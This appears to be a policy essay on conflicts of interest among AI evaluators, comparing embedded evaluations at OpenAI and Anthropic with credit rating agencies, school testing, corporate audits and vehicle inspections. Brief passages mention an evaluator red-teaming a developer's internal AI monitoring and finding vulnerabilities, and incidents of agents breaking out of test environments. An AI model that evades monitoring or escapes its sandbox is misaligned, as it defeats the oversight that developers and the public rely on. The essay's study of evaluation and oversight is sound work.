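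NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

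The rules on conversations limit what Apollo can report. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say that the company declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets the company keep some true and embarrassing facts from being published.

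Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing power and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can take complaints to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a deeper assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably be negotiating access for that assessment while it finishes its first report, which creates a client conflict even without a fee.

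Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, and mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. An evaluator that a developer might buy has an unusually strong reason to please that developer, although the reported refusal is also decent evidence of Goodfire's independence.

The redaction rights all leave readers with a similar problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed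 the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what that evidence means.

### How much is documented

METR's account of its pilot shows that dependence on access can change what an evaluator publishes. The account concerns changes to wording and secondary claims, and METR denies that its conclusions changed. This is evidence about the client conflict. Neither the pilot nor the redactions at Anthropic show an evaluator altering a finding to help a law pass, so the effect of a mandate conflict on findings can still only be inferred from incentives.

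That effect would be hard to document even if it were common. An investigator would need an evaluator's drafts and emails, or an experiment that gave many evaluators the same raw results, told half of them that a mandate was likely, and compared their reports. Economists have run a comparable experiment on client-paid auditors in another industry, but there are so few frontier AI evaluators that an experiment on them could probably detect only a very large effect.

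### Signs of bias and independence

A legislator who can't check an evaluator's claim can still ask how likely a biased evaluator would have been to make it. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that an evaluator's interests have shaped its advice, and then it publishes a finding that embarrasses a company it depends on. If 60% of unbiased evaluators would publish such a finding and only 20% of biased ones would, her suspicion should fall from 30% to 12.5%. If the evaluator instead says something that 90% of unbiased evaluators and 75% of biased ones would say, it should fall only to about 26%. (These percentages are invented.)

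A result can be strong evidence that an evaluator isn't protecting its access without being evidence against a mandate conflict. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim about low risk, and it published both its original and updated reviews. METR also announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would probably have publicized less of this. But both results suggest that developers need outside checks, so they don't help rule out a mandate conflict. METR's decision to cut GPT-5.4's time horizon by more than half is better evidence against a mandate conflict, because it made the model look less capable.

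An organisation's view is also less suspect if it held that view before it had something to sell. An evaluator that called for annual audits in 2023 and founded an audit firm in 2026 may have founded the firm because it believed audits were needed. There is more reason for suspicion if it first called for audits a month after launching an audit product. It is also a good sign when an evaluator supports measures it doesn't sell, or entry rules that a new competitor could satisfy. A long record of proposals that all require its own method is a reason for concern.

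Apollo Research's position that evaluations alone are insufficient does fairly well on these tests, though less well than it first appears to. Apollo was still a non-profit when it took this position in June 2024, but it already specialised in evaluations. It also recommended whistleblower channels, bounties for people who report problems, and databases linking test results to later accidents, none of which was an Apollo product. It wanted governments to use the accident data to drop evaluations or evaluators that didn't work, which could have lost Apollo business.

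Apollo's record on competitors is mixed. It wanted a "flourishing" field of outside evaluators and ways to evaluate them, but it also proposed a network of selected evaluators and, eventually, certification. Whether that would help newcomers depends on who does the selecting. Apollo's statement that evaluations are insufficient was also easy to make, since hardly anyone believes that tests alone can make AI safe. Apollo now sells software for monitoring AI agents, so a statement that once went slightly against its interests now also supports a product. A legislator should probably trust Apollo somewhat more because of the 2024 list, but should still examine each proposal separately.

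### How much weight to give an interested expert

Evaluators can fairly reply that having an interest in a conclusion doesn't make their argument for it wrong, and that sceptics should answer the argument directly. Apollo Research, which was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, argued in September 2026 that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Investigators can check when the problem began, regardless of what Apollo hopes to sell. Apollo also argued that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine through a public interface.

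Much expert advice is harder to check, however. When a senator asks how likely people are to lose control of AI, the answer is largely a judgement, and the senator has to decide how far to trust the person giving it. That person's interests therefore matter much more. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of this risk is too young for much of the current talk about "verifying" and "auditing". Nobody has a settled way to measure whether powerful models might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standard safety claims that outsiders could cleanly test. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The warning carries extra weight because it could reduce enthusiasm for services that METR is well placed to provide.

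If legislators refused to hear evaluators, they would depend mainly on developers, whose financial interest in the rules is far larger. University researchers and government institutes could provide some of the missing information, but few of them have examined the newest models with inside access. It is better for a committee to hear evaluators and then ask which of their claims someone without a stake could test. For instance, it could ask Apollo for the dates on which the incident developed, and ask a rival that uses another method to comment on Apollo's proposals.

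### Whether evaluation laws displace stronger ones

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence object on a more basic level. They argue that evaluations achieve little unless a law requires a particular response to a bad result, and that work on evaluations has drawn money and talented people away from the campaign for such laws. They also think developers should have to show that a potentially dangerous project is safe, whereas evaluations leave the public waiting for a tester to show that a particular model is dangerous. Meanwhile, the developer can advertise its cooperation with outside experts.

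The mandate conflict gives this objection some force. If a law requires tests, an evaluator earns fees even if nothing happens when a model fails. It might earn nothing from a law that stopped companies from building the models. Evaluators may therefore prefer regulation to prohibition for reasons besides the merits. But the critics have interests too, and at least one advises a campaign group that competes with evaluators for donations.

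Defenders of evaluations reply that legislators find it easier to pass a law when someone already knows how to enforce it. A legislature can't sensibly forbid models above a certain level of danger until somebody can measure that danger. On this view, evaluators are building the tools that a strict law would need, and the frontier AI laws in the EU, California and New York suggest that work on evaluations can lead to regulation. Defenders also compare AI with medicines, which the United States regulated in stages, as Congress first required evidence that new drugs were safe and in 1962 also required evidence that they worked.

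The defence is stronger when a law needs a measurement than when it needs political will. Critics can fairly point out that the 1962 drug law followed the thalidomide disaster, and that better tests alone might not have persuaded Congress. Neither side has shown what the people now working on evaluations would otherwise have done. Many are engineers who might have joined an AI developer rather than a campaign.

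Legislators drafting a bill can check whether it specifies what happens after a failed test. The bill could forbid the developer to release the model until it passes a second test, or it could only require the developer to publish the result. Evaluators would collect the same fee in both cases. An evaluator that supports the ban is therefore asking for a harder job without more pay, because a ban would make each finding far more expensive for the developer and increase the pressure on whoever wrote it.

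## Credit ratings and the effect of writing them into law

Credit rating agencies sold their opinions to investors for two decades before bank regulators began to rely on those opinions. Much later, the agencies started charging the borrowers they rated. Economists can compare ratings with records of who failed to repay, so they have unusually good evidence about what happens to private judgements once a law depends on them.

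A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower, known as the issuer, is to repay it. Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings run from AAA down to D, which means the issuer has defaulted. Bonds rated BBB- or better are investment grade, and those below are speculative, or "junk". Issuers with worse ratings usually pay more interest. Investors measure such differences in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. An extra ten basis points on a $100 million bond costs the issuer $100,000 a year.

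### How ratings entered the law

John Moody published the first ratings, of railway bonds, in 1909. No law or investment mandate referred to them, yet *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that they changed bond yields. Investors evidently thought the ratings were informative.

Bank regulators began using ratings after the crash of 1929. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, describes a 1931 ruling by the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises American national banks. Banks could value bonds rated BBB or higher at their purchase price, but had to write down part of the value of anything lower. In February 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying speculative bonds, as defined in "recognized rating manuals". This excluded more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 listed bonds. Bankers protested that the rule was unfair to smaller companies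 and that the rating agencies' records didn't justify such trust. Even so, ratings became much more common in the next few years.

At that time, investors still paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) suggests that photocopiers may have prompted the change, since one subscriber could now copy a report for others.

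In June 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a rule that let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. To stop anyone from setting up an agency just to give generous ratings, the SEC counted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". It accepted Moody's, S&P and Fitch at once but published no criteria for admitting others. Over the next 25 years it admitted only four more agencies, all of which disappeared through mergers or takeovers. Meanwhile, other regulators used the SEC's list in hundreds of rules on banks, pensions, insurance and housing.

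### The regulatory licence

Frank Partnoy, then a law professor at the University of San Diego, argued that these rules changed what the agencies were selling. An issuer had once paid for a rating because investors trusted it. When a rule rewarded a high rating, the issuer was also paying for the permission or saving that came with it, which Partnoy called a "regulatory license". An agency could sell that licence even if no investor believed the rating.

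Partnoy illustrates the argument with a private firm that grades meat. At first butchers pay for its grades because shoppers trust them, so passing bad meat would ruin the firm. Then the government allows shops to sell only meat with a Grade A seal from one of a few approved graders. Butchers now need the seal whatever shoppers think of it, and the firm can pass fattier meat as long as officials don't withdraw its approval. It can also charge more, because few rivals are allowed to offer the seal. By this reasoning, the rules of the 1930s did less harm than the later ones because they created demand for ratings without naming agencies.

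Some of Partnoy's best evidence comes from commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies sell to buyers such as money market funds. After several defaults, the SEC barred each fund from holding more than 5% of its assets in paper with a second-tier rating, starting in 1991. The funds' holdings of such paper fell from $24.7 billion in late 1989 to $23 million in December 1991. The extra interest that second-tier issuers paid rose from 21 basis points in June 1990 to 47 in February 1991. A related requirement for two top ratings brought Fitch 15 to 20 new clients. A recession also contributed to the fall in holdings, which had already dropped to $13.8 billion in the half-year before the SEC proposed the limit. But it is hard to see why careful funds would have cut their holdings almost to zero without the limit.

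Insurers had a similar reason to value high ratings. Under the rules Partnoy describes, an insurer needed $300,000 of capital to back $100 million of corporate bonds in the top category and $4.5 million to back the same amount rated B. Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, told the SEC in 1995 that this encouraged inflated ratings that suited everyone involved. The agency and the investment bank earned fees, the issuer sold its debt, and the insurer could buy junk bonds without holding the usual capital. An agency lost no credibility, McGuire said, "because there is no one to be misled". McGuire was criticising competitors as well as regulators, so his account isn't neutral. But the danger he describes would remain even if investors were better informed.

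### When lenient ratings pay better

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Harris, Opp and Opp, 2010; revised version published 2013) models this danger mathematically. In the model, investors are rational and understand the rating agency's incentives. The agency decides how much to spend on investigating issuers and how strict to be. Without regulation, it can earn money only if its ratings contain information, but a rule that favours highly rated bonds gives it a second source of income.

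A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that 100 companies want to sell bonds and half of them are sound. The agency can find out which ones by spending $20,000 per company. If investors know that it checks, a high rating saves a sound company $100,000 in interest, and the agency can charge that much. It earns $5 million in fees from the 50 sound companies, spends $2 million on checks and keeps $3 million. If it gave every company a high rating without checking, investors would learn nothing and no company would pay.

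Suppose a law makes any highly rated bond cheaper for banks to hold. Banks will then accept a lower interest rate on it, which saves the issuer money whether or not the rating is accurate. The agency can add that saving to its fee.

| Legal benefit of each high rating | Agency's profit if it rates accurately | Agency's profit if it rates everyone highly |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $0 |
| $40,000 | $5 million | $4 million |
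| $80,000 | $7 million | $8 million |

Leniency becomes more profitable once the benefit exceeds $60,000. The agency then sells 100 licences that carry no information, although it has deceived nobody. If the checks cost $40,000 per company instead of $20,000, that threshold falls to $20,000. Ratings of complex securities, which are expensive to analyse, are therefore more prone to inflation than ratings of simple ones.

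In the full model, a modest legal benefit can make ratings more informative, for instance if closer checks would reveal more sound issuers that qualify for it. Inflation dominates only when the benefit is large enough. The model leaves out much of what restrains real agencies, including lawsuits and the fear of losing official recognition.

### Evidence that legal recognition changed prices and ratings

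Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan, in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010), compared bond yields before and after the SEC recognised Dominion Bond Rating Service in February 2003. Dominion, a Canadian agency, had been rating companies for years. Investors already had its opinions, so any new effect probably came from the ratings' new legal status. After recognition, a one-step better rating from Dominion was associated with a yield about 39 basis points lower, or $390,000 a year on a $100 million bond. The effect was larger near the border between investment grade and junk, where many rules applied. This makes it less likely that investors were simply impressed by the SEC's approval.

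That study estimated the value of the licence but didn't test whether agencies became less accurate. Behr and colleagues tested this for the 1975 rule. They compared defaults until the end of 1987 among bonds Moody's had rated by the end of May 1975 and bonds it rated between July 1975 and December 1978. In the earlier group, 2.18% defaulted. The rate in the later group was 4.28 percentage points higher, and a somewhat smaller gap remained among bonds with the same rating. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, so that change can't easily explain a break in 1975. The researchers also repeated the test with false dates for the rule and found no similar effect.

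The change was larger for bonds with Moody's lowest investment-grade rating, just above junk, where a generous rating would have been worth most to an issuer. These bonds were 19.5 percentage points more likely to fall to junk later if Moody's had rated them after the rule rather than before it. The two groups aren't perfectly matched because the later one contains newly issued bonds, while the earlier one contains bonds that had already survived for some time.

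Lower-rated companies were still more likely to default than higher-rated ones, so the ratings remained useful for ranking borrowers by risk even though Moody's standards had slipped. Partnoy had written that the agencies no longer needed much of a reputation. Behr and colleagues call their own hypothesis "not so bold", and their results support a milder version of Partnoy's theory.

### Evidence on who pays and how many compete

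S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 provides a test of the client conflict. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers, but the difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too. The paper estimates that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly 10 basis points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that seemed likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating.

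This is good evidence that payment affected ratings, but the higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that ratings from agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to ratings from agencies that charged investors, and interprets the higher ratings as a sign of better information. Issuers may show confidential plans to an agency they have hired, and fees from issuers may pay for more analysts.

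Charging investors also creates conflicts, because an investor who already owns a bond would lose money if its rating fell. In an experiment, *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that the paying client's position biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, with three paid by issuers. Of those three, S&P was more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was about as accurate or less so. The payment model was clearly not the only thing that mattered, and a theoretical paper, *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, argues that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than who paid for them did.

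Competition can make rating agencies more lenient, because issuers can take their business to whichever agency gives them the highest rating. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines the growth of Fitch, which gained market share at different speeds in different industries. Where Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, by a fraction of a step on average. Their ratings also matched market yields less closely and predicted defaults less well.

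However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in some other way. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled more strictly for differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings. This weakens the first study's case against competition, but nobody has shown that adding a third large agency improved ratings.

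### The mortgage ratings of 2006

The worst failure involved securities backed by home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Only six private-sector American companies had that rating in early 2010. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Its revenue from rating complex securities rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006.

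All the conditions in the rating-inflation model were present. The securities were complicated and costly to analyse. A few investment banks brought the agencies a great deal of business and could take it elsewhere. The legal benefit of a high rating was also large. Under American rules, a bank needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million to hold the same amount of securities with one of the top two ratings.

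The 83% figure measures how badly the ratings failed, not why. House prices fell across the country at once, which the agencies' models had treated as very unlikely, and an honest agency with the same model would have made many of the same mistakes. A fraud suit that the US government brought against S&P in February 2013 provided better evidence about motives. White, in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, treats the suit as a reminder of the agencies' role in the crisis. S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion without admitting to breaking the law, but it acknowledged in an agreed statement of facts that its decisions about testing and introducing updates to one rating model depended partly on how they would affect its business with issuers.

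### What the agencies lobbied for

There is little evidence that the agencies campaigned for the rules that enriched them. The protests of 1936 came from banks. Partnoy describes regulators acting on their own worries about unsafe bonds, and reports no campaign by the agencies for the Comptroller's rulings.

Nobody has shown that the agencies asked for the 1975 list, but the record is too thin to rule it out. Behr and colleagues call the rule largely unexpected because they found no news reports of public discussion beforehand. However, Partnoy cites a November 1973 notice in which the SEC had already used the phrase "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" in a proposed version of the rule. The agencies therefore had over a year and a half to make their views known. Newspapers might have ignored a dull capital rule, and they would not have reported private meetings.

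Later documents show that at least one agency, Moody's, argued against its own licence. In a 1995 speech, McGuire asked regulators to stop relying on ratings and called the practice a "chronic sickness" in the business. Partnoy found it odd that Moody's would attack rules that protected it. He suggested that the company thought it would do well in open competition and feared that further regulation would follow. Both motives are self-interested, but they led Moody's to oppose a mandate that increased demand for its product.

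Partnoy also writes that agencies had argued for a rating system for mutual funds like the one for bonds. That would be closer to lobbying for a mandate, although the article he cites describes proposals by regulators outside the United States. GlobalCapital's *Canadian Rating Agency Hopes To Get SEC Reg Status* reports that Dominion's American head was confident the SEC would approve the company's petition for a licence. But Dominion was asking for an advantage its rivals already had, and its success made the market slightly more open.

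The agencies lobbied more visibly over how regulators should supervise them. In 2005 S&P told a House subcommittee that a bill to open up the market raised free-speech problems under the First Amendment. Demos, an advocacy group opposed to the agencies, later accused them of working hard to preserve a business model that was "bad for everybody else". That accusation concerns the way issuers pay for ratings, and isn't evidence that the agencies had persuaded anyone to write ratings into law.

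The case that legal reliance made ratings worse is therefore much stronger than the case that the agencies lobbied for that reliance. This matters for AI evaluators because a mandate could damage the quality of their work even if they had never asked for one. To detect that problem, legislators would have to examine what a bill rewards rather than who lobbied for it.

### The reforms and their results

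Congress first tried to let in more competitors. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the SEC's informal approvals with a registration process that had published criteria and deadlines for decisions. It also forbade the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings. In its rules under the Act, the SEC (2007) still described laws as using recognised status to "confer regulatory benefits". The Act thus made the status easier to get without making it less valuable. About ten agencies now have it, but Moody's, S&P and Fitch still produce more than 90% of outstanding ratings.

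After the crisis, Congress tried to remove the licence. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to replace its references to credit ratings with other standards of creditworthiness. Partnoy had made a similar proposal in 1999, but he wanted regulators to use credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand from risky borrowers. The SEC took until 2015 to remove the rating requirement from its main rule for money market funds. State insurance regulators, whom the section doesn't bind, continued to use ratings for many bonds, as did private investment contracts. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) concluded that the reforms had failed and that regulators had frustrated Congress's intentions.

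Dodd-Frank also exposed the agencies to more lawsuits. In July 2010 it repealed an exemption that had protected recognised agencies from liability as experts when issuers quoted their ratings in offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. This stopped new public sales of some asset-backed securities, because SEC rules required those securities to disclose their ratings. Within days the SEC told Ford's finance company that it wouldn't enforce the requirement, and it later extended that promise indefinitely, which let the agencies keep refusing and so avoid the new liability.

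A third idea was to stop issuers from choosing which agency rated them. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have had a public board pick the agency that gave each complex security its first rating. An agency would have gained nothing by pleasing a particular bank, and the board could have sent more work to agencies with accurate records. Critics feared that guaranteed assignments would make agencies lazy and that investors would take the board's choice as official approval. The final Act asked the SEC to study the plan and to adopt it unless another system would work better. The SEC reported on the options in December 2012 but never adopted the plan, so it remains untested. Some reformers now propose a similar system for assigning auditors to AI developers.

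Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), found that agencies rated corporate bonds lower after the Act, but no more accurately. The agencies gave more speculative ratings to companies that didn't default within the following year, and investors reacted less to their downgrades. These effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small share and Moody's and Standard & Poor's had more reputation to protect. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang concluded that the agencies had become more concerned with protecting themselves. An agency that fears blame for missing a default can rate every company a little lower without learning anything more about them.

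The study covers ordinary corporate bonds, where ratings had never failed as badly as they did for mortgage securities, and only the first few years, before regulators had finished removing ratings from their rules. It is better evidence about the threat of lawsuits and penalties than about the effect of ending the licence.

### What carries over to AI audits

The licence argument applies most directly to laws that reward a clean audit, for instance with protection from lawsuits, permission to release a model or access to government contracts. Developers would then have a reason to buy a favourable report even from an auditor nobody trusts. A law that requires an audit but attaches no consequences to the result also creates demand for audits, but it gives developers less reason to seek a lenient auditor. They would still prefer a favourable report for the sake of their reputations.

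The FRONTIER Act's accredited auditors would probably hold a position like that of the SEC's recognised agencies, three of which kept their early advantage for decades. The SEC's list lasted so long partly because it had no published criteria. A law with clear criteria and decision deadlines would avoid that mistake, but the aftermath of the 2006 Act suggests that a fair application process alone doesn't break up an established group.

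AI auditors' incentives look more like those of agencies rating mortgage securities than those of agencies rating ordinary companies. An agency with thousands of corporate clients loses little revenue if one leaves, but an AI auditor may have only two or three large clients. Its work is also expensive enough that skipping some of it would noticeably increase its profit.

The greatest difference between bond ratings and AI evaluations is that outsiders can eventually check bond ratings against defaults. Behr and colleagues had 2,466 observations and twelve years of defaults. If auditors examined six frontier developers a year for ten years and issued 60 clean reports, and serious failures followed at the same two rates as the defaults in that study, we would expect about 1.3 failures with good auditing and about 3.9 with poor auditing. Even after ten years, chance could account for much of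 that gap. Catastrophes would be an even worse measure of auditing quality, because even one would be too many and 60 reports without one would prove little. Reports of smaller incidents, such as agents breaking out of test environments, are more common and could supply some of the missing data if developers disclose them consistently.

Bond investors can also watch market prices, which often fall before an agency downgrades a company. No market puts a daily price on the danger from an AI model. Insurance premiums might come closest, but they reflect only the losses that a policy covers. Regulators who lost faith in credit ratings could therefore at least consider using credit spreads instead, but a legislature would have no ready substitute for AI audits.

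Credit ratings and AI evaluations also differ in who suffers from a bad judgement. An insurer that buys an overrated bond risks its own money and may do so knowingly. People harmed by an AI system that an auditor wrongly cleared may never have used it or read the report, so they have no chance to demand a stricter auditor beforehand.

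## Certification and inspection markets

Credit rating agencies gained their legal role largely without seeking it. Test publishers, audit firms and vehicle inspectors have lobbied more openly over laws that require others to buy their services, and independent researchers have measured how much the public has benefited from those laws. Researchers have also studied what happens when companies and car owners choose their own inspectors, most directly in an experiment on factory audits in India.

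### School tests in the United States

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, raised the number of reading and maths tests that federal law required of American states from three in each subject to seven. A 1994 law had required one test per subject in each of three age ranges. The new law required one every year from third to eighth grade and one in high school.

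Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated in 2003 that states would spend between $1.9 billion and $5.3 billion on the required tests by 2008. Most of the difference came from the type of question, because people have to score written answers, while machines can score multiple-choice ones. A few large publishers held most of the contracts, so they stood to gain from the law, and to gain even more if states chose written questions.

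The Center for Media and Democracy, a group critical of the industry, counted more than $20 million of state and federal lobbying by Pearson, McGraw-Hill, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt and the non-profit Educational Testing Service between 2009 and 2014. But the Act had passed long before then, and the companies also had textbooks and other products to lobby about. Federal disclosure forms list the bills a lobbyist worked on but not the client's position, so the total can't show how much was spent defending compulsory tests.

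The best-documented pressure for the tests came from people who didn't sell them. Bush had campaigned on the results of a similar system in Texas, and business groups wanted to hold schools accountable for their performance. When Congress considered loosening the requirement in 2015, civil-rights organisations argued for keeping it, because annual scores showed which schools were failing black, Hispanic and disabled pupils. The Every Student Succeeds Act, passed that December, kept the testing schedule and gave states more freedom in how they used the scores. This resembles Yandle's alliance of "bootleggers", who profit from a rule, and "Baptists", who support it on moral grounds, with most of the visible support here coming from the Baptists.

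Ties were closer in Texas, where Sandy Kress, who had helped design the federal law as an adviser to Bush, later lobbied for Pearson, the state's main testing contractor. In 2013, after protests by parents, the legislature cut the number of end-of-course exams that pupils needed to graduate from fifteen to five. The same law included a rare safeguard aimed directly at the mandate conflict. It made it an offence for a testing contractor's agents to sit on committees advising state education officials about the tests, or to contribute to the campaigns of State Board of Education candidates.

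Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), compared states that already held schools accountable for test scores with states that had to start because of the No Child Left Behind Act. They found that by 2007 the Act had raised fourth-grade maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to roughly the 59th percentile. They found no similar gain in reading. Coaching is an unlikely explanation for the maths gain because they used a national test that carried no penalties for schools. The Act also threatened schools with sanctions for poor results, so nobody can say how much the tests would have achieved without the threats.

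### Audits of companies' internal controls

In 2002, audit firms gained a legal mandate for more of their work, and they then spent years trying to stop Congress from narrowing it. The mandate came from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, with a Senate vote of 99 to 0. Section 404(a) requires a listed company's managers to report each year on its internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. For example, a control might stop the clerk who adds new suppliers from also approving payments to them. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine the controls and give its own opinion.

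The audit profession had not campaigned for this Act and had resisted much of it, including the board that now oversees auditors and the restrictions on selling consulting to audit clients. Section 404(b) still brought auditors a lot of business, especially at first, because the 2004 auditing standard required detailed checks of many minor controls. In 2007, regulators replaced it with a standard that let auditors concentrate on the greatest risks, a change that few people outside accounting noticed. In a survey the SEC published in 2009, companies subject to section 404(b) reported that complying with all of section 404 cost them an average of $2.87 million a year before the change and $2.33 million after it. These costs, which include staff time as well as audit fees, fell by about 19%.

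The main fight was over small companies. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, and in 2010 Congress proposed to exempt them permanently. The Center for Audit Quality, a lobby group whose governing board includes the heads of the largest audit firms, opposed the exemption, as did the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders. Both groups lost. In 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted many others with revenue below $100 million, estimating that each would save about $210,000 a year. The audit firms are rich and well connected, but they faced opposition from thousands of companies that did not want to pay them.

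Section 404(b) is probably a mandate worth having, even though its defenders profit from it. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay, 2017) studied companies that were exempt between 2007 and 2014. It estimated that the exemption saved them $388 million in audit fees. But some managers had reported that their controls worked when they probably didn't, and their companies then left the faults in place. The study estimated that this reduced earnings by $719 million, nearly twice the saving. It also found that share prices took longer to reflect the problems, a delay it valued at $935 million. The $935 million mostly reflects which investors bore the losses, so adding it to the $719 million would exaggerate the harm.

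These estimates depend on a statistical model of which companies were hiding weaknesses, and an earlier study was less favourable. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below the $75 million line when the rules first took effect. The companies that had to comply reported more cautious earnings, but their audit fees rose sharply and their market value fell. The 2004 auditing standard was still in force, which may explain part of the difference. The case for requiring audits of large companies is stronger than either study suggests, because audit costs rise much more slowly than company size while shareholders' potential losses keep growing.

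### More frequent vehicle inspections in Europe

EU law requires a car to have its first roadworthiness test after four years and another every two years after that, though member states can be stricter. In July 2012 the European Commission proposed yearly tests from the sixth year. Under the proposal, a car scrapped just after it turned fourteen would have had ten tests instead of six, so inspection companies in countries that applied the minimum would have gained a lot of work from their existing customers.

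The idea of testing older cars more often came partly from the inspectors. CITA, an international association of vehicle-inspection organisations, led a study called *AUTOFORE* (2007), which the European Commission helped to fund. The study recommended the change and estimated that the benefits would exceed the costs. CITA's members include government agencies as well as private companies such as the TÜVs, and outside researchers took part in the study. When the Commission published its proposal, it said that the whole package, which also covered motorcycles and roadside checks of lorries, could save 1,200 lives a year.

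Motoring clubs and several governments objected to the cost, and the directive the EU adopted in April 2014 kept the old testing intervals for cars. The Commission tried again in April 2025, proposing yearly tests for cars and vans over ten years old.

The public benefit of extra tests is doubtful. Peter Christensen and Rune Elvik found in *Effects on accidents of periodic motor vehicle inspection in Norway* (2007) that cars with technical defects had more accidents and that inspections led owners to repair many defects, but that inspected cars did not go on to have fewer accidents. Perhaps the repaired defects were rarely the dangerous ones, or drivers took less care in a car that had just passed. Alex Hoagland and Trevor Woolley similarly found in *It's No Accident* (2018) that deaths and injuries from accidents caused by car failure did not rise significantly after New Jersey stopped testing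 the mechanical safety of private cars in 2010.

Neither study tested the exact change that CITA wanted, and a small effect on deaths is hard to detect because few accidents have mechanical causes. Still, the inspectors had used the number of dangerous defects to estimate how many accidents they would prevent, while the later studies counted actual accidents. An AI evaluator can reason the same way as the inspectors, counting the faults its tests find in models and assuming that a law requiring more tests would prevent a matching number of disasters.

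### The factory audits of Gujarat

The best evidence on the client conflict comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India with some of the country's most polluted rivers. In 1996 the state's High Court, dissatisfied with government inspections, ordered factories that might pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

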